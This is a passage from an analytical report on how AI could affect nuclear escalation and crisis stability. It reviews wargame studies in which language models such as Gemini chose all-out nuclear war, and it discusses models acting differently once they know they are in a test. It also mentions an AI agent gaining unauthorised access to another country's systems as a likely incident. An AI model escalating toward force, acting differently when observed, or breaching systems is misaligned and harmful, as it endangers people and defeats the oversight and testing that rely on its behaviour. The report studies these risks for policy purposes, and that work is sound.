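Payne's invented scenarios sometimes encourage players to use nuclear weapons. He wrote in the first-strike scenario that success "requires decisive nuclear action", so when Gemini chose all-out war there, it was partly following the text. But the wording didn't force escalation, since Claude opened the same scenario by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence might be wrong and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. The benchmark's scenarios draw on research into real crises, and military officers judged a sample of them valid, but the same two people wrote them all.

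Fixed lists of actions can also distort the results, because real advisers can suggest consulting allies, sending a private message or waiting for better intelligence. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to some questions. The models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control, where every other option was a form of conditional cooperation. Across all topics, two reviewers compared 40 alternatives proposed by the models with the same model's usual answers. At least one reviewer matched 28 of them to the model's most common choice. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The lists therefore left out some useful diplomatic options, but they probably did not create the models' readiness to threaten nuclear force.

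Scoring is a more serious problem for Payne's experiment. His rules rewarded the side that escalated further, and a threat to destroy cities earned its full value only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. Both sides lost forces in combat, but he describes no penalty for destroyed cities. A concession could only lose ground, so the absence of concessions partly reflects the rules of the game. For the same reason, a high win rate is not a sign of good strategic judgement.

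Payne could reply that the models never saw the numbers and that GPT-5.2 kept showing restraint in open-ended games even though it lost them. Scoring also cannot explain the benchmark's results, because the benchmark had no winner. A fairer game would give both sides a poor result after a nuclear war and a tolerable one after a compromise.

The models may also have known that they were in a game. In one game, Claude wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which is not how a leader would describe a real crisis. A model can behave very differently when told it is in a game, as GPT-6 Astra's drone targeting showed, so the models might be more cautious if they believed the crisis was real.

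Human players also know that they are in a game, and military staff would often use these models for hypothetical planning. The simulations are good evidence of how the models would behave in such planning, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real emergency, when they might receive intelligence reports and orders instead of a scenario.

### Older models and text-only tests

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 are several generations old. Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when Payne published his results in February 2026, and OpenAI has since followed GPT-5.2 with GPT-6 Astra. The exact percentages should not be applied to current models, which may be more or less cautious. Inconsistency and sensitivity to deadlines are good reasons to test each new version, including those adapted for the armed forces.

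All of these experiments presented the crisis as text, without satellite images, radar data or intercepted signals, so they cannot show how an error in multimodal fusion would affect strategic advice. The closest evidence is the Vals AI test with drone images, but the models' task there was to pick targets, not to advise a government.

Researchers could fill this gap by giving a model the same version of the launcher case many times, with sensor data that sometimes showed a launcher and sometimes a decoy. The accompanying report would either include the 0.87 figure or say only "high confidence". Comparing the recommendations would show how much escalation came from the false identification and how much from omitting the uncertainty.

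## Arguments about escalation and nuclear stability

Nobody can measure how often AI would lead to nuclear war, so the case that it raises the risk relies on reasoning about cause and effect. In a 2025 analysis, SIPRI distinguishes three uses of AI that could affect this risk. AI could help run nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders. It could steer a nuclear weapon, such as Russia's Poseidon underwater drone, which will reportedly operate autonomously. Or it could serve a purely conventional military purpose, like the targeting software in the launcher case.

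SIPRI concentrates on conventional military uses of AI because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites look for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An attack meant to weaken a conventional force can therefore also damage a nuclear one, or appear to.

### Less time to decide

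AI helps armed forces find targets and plan strikes faster. An opponent who expects a faster attack has to respond faster, and leaders who decide in a hurry make more mistakes. This argument is strongest for states that may launch their missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, and in both countries the leader alone can order a strike.

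Other states have more time. France does not launch on warning, and China and India usually store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer to launch, whatever their software recommended.

Faster software can also give a leader more time to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose an incoming missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, staff need eight minutes to confirm the warning, and an order to retaliate takes four minutes to carry out. The leader has three minutes to decide. If software cuts confirmation to three minutes and the missile's flight time stays the same, the leader has eight minutes.

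Her government could waste those extra minutes. At Minab, commanders used the time that software saved to approve a long target list rather than to check each target. But a leader deciding on nuclear retaliation has a much stronger reason to wait than an officer with a thousand targets to approve. She would hurry mainly for fear of losing her weapons before she could use them. The danger of speed therefore depends largely on how vulnerable her forces are.

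In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council report, Kunertova (2026) recommends that NATO delegate command authority in advance for situations that leave very little time to decide. This could prevent paralysis, but it would move decisions to officers who know less about the political situation. Her recommendation concerns AI-enabled warfare in general, not the launch of nuclear weapons.

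### Opposing machines that react to each other

Two autonomous systems could also escalate a clash between them. For this to happen, both must be able to act without approval, each must treat the other's actions as a reason to act, and they must respond to each other several times before anyone intervenes.

The usual comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which American regulators described in a joint report that September. A fund's software began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. It set its selling rate as a fixed share of recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's software sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with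 only about 200 more than they started with. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day and regained most of the loss within about half an hour.

Something similar could happen on a border. Suppose two patrol systems each launch as many drones as they detect on the other side. Neither government has told its system to escalate, but each system counts 20 percent too many drones because its fusion program sometimes counts two reports of one drone as two drones. Ten drones on one side lead to 12 on the other, then about 14, and the tenth response is about 62. If each response takes 30 seconds, all ten take five minutes.

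The comparison with the stock market has several limits. Drones have to fly to their targets and they run out of ammunition, so a clash between them would usually develop more slowly than a market crash, although cyberattacks and jamming could develop as quickly. The exchange could also stop everyone from trading at once. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, after which the price began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Enemies have no shared authority that could pause the fighting, and deaths can't be reversed.

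Shutting down automated systems is safer in war than in markets. Many trading firms switched off their programs when prices began to behave strangely, which left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. If a patrol system stops launching drones when events look strange, the clash is more likely to end. A limit of 20 drones would stop the escalation in the border example at the fourth response, and an army can test such a limit without access to its enemy's software. But an enemy who learns the limit can send 30 drones, knowing that the system won't match them.

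The legal scholar Ashley Deeks lists unintended interaction between two AI systems as a possible cause of a mistaken use of force. Her brief appears in Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, from an Australian National University project on decisions to go to war. Deeks suggests testing the systems of Australia and its closest intelligence partners against one another. Such tests would reveal some kinds of feedback, but the partners cannot test an enemy's secret systems.

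The argument soundly describes what could happen, but the likelihood is unknown because the best military evidence is a single RAND wargame in which fast autonomous systems caused unintended escalation.

### A machine's act mistaken for a government's decision

An autonomous weapon may do something its government did not intend or barely noticed. The opponent sees the act but not the software or orders behind it, and may conclude that the government has decided to widen the war.

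This is most plausible when the act leaves little physical evidence. Jiang (2026), writing on Chinese concerns about space and cyber weapons, describes laser, microwave and jamming attacks on satellites. These attacks can be reversible and hard to trace, so a state might use them to probe its opponent in a crisis. If an autonomous jammer blinds an early-warning satellite for ten minutes, the satellite's owner may be unable to tell whether the cause was a fault, a probe or the start of a nuclear attack.

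Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, according to SIPRI. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that may lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which shows that an attack on nuclear forces does not automatically cause nuclear escalation. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had little reason to think the strikes were the first step of a nuclear attack. The same strikes by the United States would have been much more alarming.

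Kunertova argues that the nuclear threshold depends on the target, the physical damage and the number of casualties, and that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower it. At a closed workshop in Washington, experts considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They judged it politically unacceptable for NATO to disable the drones with the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

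The workshop is modest evidence, because the participants were policy experts and scholars choosing NATO's response, not predicting Russia's. But Kunertova argues persuasively that a government that loses a radar will care more about the radar than about the software that guided the drone. She also writes that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation. The two claims are compatible, since AI could leave the escalation threshold unchanged and still make accidents that cross it more frequent.

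After an accident, a government could say that its machine had made a mistake, but Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive machine errors less readily than human ones. The statement would also be weak evidence of an accident, because a government might say the same after a deliberate attack. Suppose the opponent initially thinks the two are equally likely. If governments claim an accident after 95 percent of accidents and 60 percent of deliberate attacks, the claim raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 61 percent. Grounding the remaining drones would be more convincing, because a government in the middle of an attack would be reluctant to do it.

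### A faulty picture passed up to leaders

Fusion software can also mislead the side using it. It may make an error or assign too much confidence to its output, and a summary may then omit any remaining uncertainty. A leader with no independent source of information has little chance of noticing.

In the launcher case, suppose the object has an 87 percent chance of being a launcher. If it is one, it has a 70 percent chance of carrying a nuclear warhead, and if it does, there is a 70 percent chance that the crew is preparing to fire. A summary could fairly describe each of these as likely, and the leader could then conclude that the neighbour is preparing a nuclear launch, even though the probability that all three are true is only 43 percent.

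SIPRI, like Ogîgău-Neamțiu, considers AI better at predicting where a missile will land than at judging what an opponent intends. The wording and layout of a summary can also push a leader towards escalation even when the software recommends nothing. Some of SIPRI's evidence is weaker than this reasoning. It cites Rivera's simulations for the claim that language models escalate more than people do, but the simulations had no human players. It also says that AI cannot exercise doubt, yet in Payne's first-strike scenario Claude held back because the intelligence might be wrong.

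The same warning can also imply very different probabilities of attack in peacetime and in a crisis. Suppose an alarm is 10,000 times as likely to sound during an attack as when there is none (a likelihood ratio of 10,000). The table gives the probability of an attack after the alarm sounds if the probability beforehand was one in a million, as it might be on a quiet day, or one in a thousand, as it might be in a crisis. The radar in the table is independent of the alarm, reports 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false report 1 percent of the time.

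| Evidence | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Alarm, and the radar reports an attack | 50% | 99.9% |
| Alarm, but the radar reports nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

The officers who dismissed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were right, but the same alarms would have been much harder to dismiss during a war. The last row shows the value of waiting for independent evidence. In a crisis, if radar detects nothing for a few minutes, the probability of a real attack falls from 91 percent to 9 percent.

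Crises can also make false alarms more common, because both sides move missiles, fly more aircraft and jam each other's sensors. If false alarms become ten times as frequent, the likelihood ratio falls to 1,000. The same alarm in a crisis then implies a 50 percent chance of attack, but software tested only in peacetime would still report 91 percent.

The starting probability may also be wrong. Suppose a fusion program raised it to one in 1,000, partly by counting several copies of one report on enemy preparations, when the correct figure was one in 100,000. With the correct figure, the alarm would imply a 9 percent chance of attack, but the error would not be apparent from the alarm.

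Leaders received inaccurate assessments long before AI, and people are often bad at updating probabilities from new evidence. A program that displayed the starting probability, the likelihood ratio and the origin of each report could help a leader more than an officer who says only that the warning looks real. For this to work, the designers would have to show the uncertainty, and the leader's staff would have to keep it in the summary.

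### Finding a nuclear force

All four dangers become worse if leaders fear losing their second-strike capability. Nuclear forces have survived mainly because they are hard to destroy, hard to find or too numerous to attack at once. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is eroding these protections. By their calculation, the chance that an American submarine-launched missile would destroy a hardened silo rose from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent in 2017. Sensors have also become more varied, and they produce sharper images, watch an area for longer and send data faster. Lieber and Press conclude that cutting nuclear arsenals is becoming riskier, since a small force is easier to destroy completely.

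Fusion could help track submarines by connecting brief sightings that would mean little on their own. Suppose satellite images show that a submarine has left port, and it travels at 20 kilometres an hour. Ten hours later it could be anywhere within 200 kilometres of the port, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres if there is open sea on all sides. If an underwater microphone then picks up a faint sound that matches the submarine, the search area an hour later is only about 1,300 square kilometres. A fusion program that compared such sounds with ship movements and ocean conditions could keep the search area small for days.

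An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation must find every submarine. If it finds each one with probability p, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of four escapes is

1 − p⁴

If the attacker finds each submarine with probability 0.9, at least one escapes detection 34 percent of the time. At 0.99, this falls to 4 percent. The attacker must also destroy the submarines it finds. If it finds each submarine with probability 0.99 and destroys each one it finds with probability 0.9, at least one survives 37 percent of the time.

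The assumption of independence matters here too. Suppose the attacker has one detection method that finds all four submarines on 90 percent of days and none on the others. Each submarine is still found with probability 0.9, but the chance that at least one escapes falls from 34 percent to 10 percent. A fleet whose submarines all share one weakness is less safe than it would seem if each submarine's chance of escape were treated as independent.

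A 4 percent chance that at least one submarine would survive may still be enough to deter an attack, because one submarine can carry dozens of nuclear warheads. But the submarines' owner would face a 96 percent chance of losing all of them if attacked. Fear of that loss may lead the owner to build more weapons, put them on higher alert or decide to use them early, even if the attacker is deterred.

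SIPRI expects the main second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, while smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. It adds that worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. An opponent's progress in AI can therefore affect a state's nuclear policy before anyone has shown that the technology works.

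### Deception and decoys

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist challenges the idea that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. He argues that AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. The searcher has to interpret its sensor data correctly, and the hider can manufacture some of that data.

Cheap decoys give an advantage to a state that is hiding its missile launchers. If it has 20 launchers and 80 decoys that the enemy cannot tell apart from them, the enemy must destroy 100 objects instead of 20. Fusion means that a decoy has to mislead several sensors at once, but researchers have done this with a single object in laboratory tests. A state can also design and test decoys for years before it needs them.

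A submarine is harder to imitate than a truck, though an uncrewed underwater vehicle could copy its sound. Quieter engines and new patrol routes might do more to keep submarines hidden. Neither Lieber and Press nor Geist can settle with public evidence whether detection or concealment has the advantage, because states keep secret their best methods for both.

Deception is also a limited source of stability, because secret decoys may save the launchers without deterring an attack. An enemy that does not know about the decoys will think it has found every launcher. To deter, a state must let its enemy suspect that some targets are false without revealing which. Even good decoys may not reassure the defender, who cannot be sure that they have fooled the enemy. Geist's argument therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting a first strike to fail than for expecting states not to fear one.

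### How AI could make a crisis safer

The Australian project also collected arguments for using AI in a crisis. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could improve "security dilemma sensibility", a leader's ability to recognise that the other side may be acting out of fear and that their own actions may have caused it. They use thought experiments based on the Cuban Missile Crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for war.

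In the launcher case, software might find that the neighbour had moved its launchers into woodland during each of its last six autumn exercises. This pattern, which an analyst could miss under pressure, would give the leader an innocent explanation to consider. But a thought experiment can only show that such help is possible, and data on what governments fear are scarce. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying too heavily on AI could weaken diplomacy, since software cannot replace the trust that leaders build face to face.

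Benjamin Zala, another contributor, thinks AI could help protect nuclear forces. A state could use it to look for signs that an enemy can detect its submarines, and to calculate evasive manoeuvres during an attack. If the software found nothing, leaders would have less reason to launch early. Zala also suggests using pattern recognition to verify arms control agreements. He recommends limiting what armed forces use AI-assisted warning data for, and wants risk assessments to cover early warning and conventional weapons as well as launch orders.

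Better warning systems would also reduce the number of false alarms that leaders have to judge. A system that checks for an attack once a minute and is wrong once in 10,000 checks would raise about 53 false alarms a year. Cutting the error rate to one in a million would reduce this to about one every two years. But the remaining alarms would be more credible, and officers who rarely saw a false one might be slower to question the next one.

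The stabilising uses mostly give leaders information or time, while the dangerous ones mostly let machines act or encourage leaders to act sooner. A government could in principle adopt the first kind without the second, but separating them may be difficult in practice, because software that detects threats to a country's own submarines can probably also help find an enemy's.

### Pledges to keep humans in control

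SIPRI reported in 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues later counted seven that had done so in some form. France, Britain and the United States made the commitment in a 2022 paper for the conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the same principle in November 2024.

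These pledges address the most extreme danger, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. RSIS points out that the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit AI in the rest of nuclear command, control and communications, where both China and the United States are exploring its use. RSIS considers it unrealistic to expect the two countries to agree on such a limit given their current relations.

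The pledges leave a large gap. If a leader orders a launch because faulty software estimated a 91 percent chance of an attack, a human has still made the decision, so her state has kept its promise. The pledges also don't restrict conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, such as the munition in the launcher case. They may not even restrict a weapon like Poseidon once a person has ordered its launch. Other states can't easily check the software, so a government could break its promise in secret.

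SIPRI thinks that requiring several people to authorise a launch at different stages could reduce the risks from both technical failures and automation bias. This would help most if those people had independent sources of information. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, from the Asia-Pacific nuclear policy research network APLN, also calls for nuclear fail-safe mechanisms, which would offer protection when a person in the loop makes the wrong choice.

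### Chinese writing on escalation

Chinese researchers have made many of the same arguments. The European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) catalogued a growing Chinese-language literature a year before Xi and Biden's pledge. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, quotes scholars linked to the Chinese air force who expect AI to "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others worry that competition will lead states to deploy systems before testing them properly, and that unexpected behaviour could cause accidental nuclear conflict.

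Much of this writing treats American AI as the main danger. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that American military AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes. Jiang raises similar concerns about Starlink satellites and Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. Authors in a rival state have an incentive to blame the United States, but their fears matter even if exaggerated, because Chinese leaders may act on them.

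China may also be moving towards a launch-on-warning nuclear posture, in which faulty warnings are most dangerous. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that China is developing early-warning capabilities for this posture, which gives it more reason to use AI to process warning data. This could reduce the extra time that China now gains by storing warheads apart from launchers. Chinese experts disagree about how much AI-enabled conventional weapons threaten their country's nuclear forces and how well remote sensors can find submarines. In an April 2025 article, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways AI in nuclear command could increase the risk of escalation.

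### The US-China talks of 2026

The two governments began to discuss these risks again in 2026. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and planned the next round of talks for November, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026).

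The planned US-China AI incident channel could help when a machine's act looks like a national decision, because one government could warn the other before it drew its own conclusions. But civilian incidents may come first. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in the other country. He says both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Even then, a call would take minutes, too long to interrupt systems that react to each other within seconds.

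Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the United States expected to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

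Bessent then announced a military understanding between the two leaders but described it in two ways. In the interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The first version could restrict a drone that picks its own target, while the second would let a commander start a campaign and leave thousands of later attacks to machines.

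VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a practical task for the new dialogue, and neither side would have to reveal how its own systems work.

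On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* adds that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers. China still refuses to limit its arsenal until the other two make deep cuts. It has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while Russia and the United States have over 5,000 each. Better methods of finding submarines and mobile launchers would give China another reason to refuse, because a smaller force can lose fewer weapons before it is unable to retaliate.
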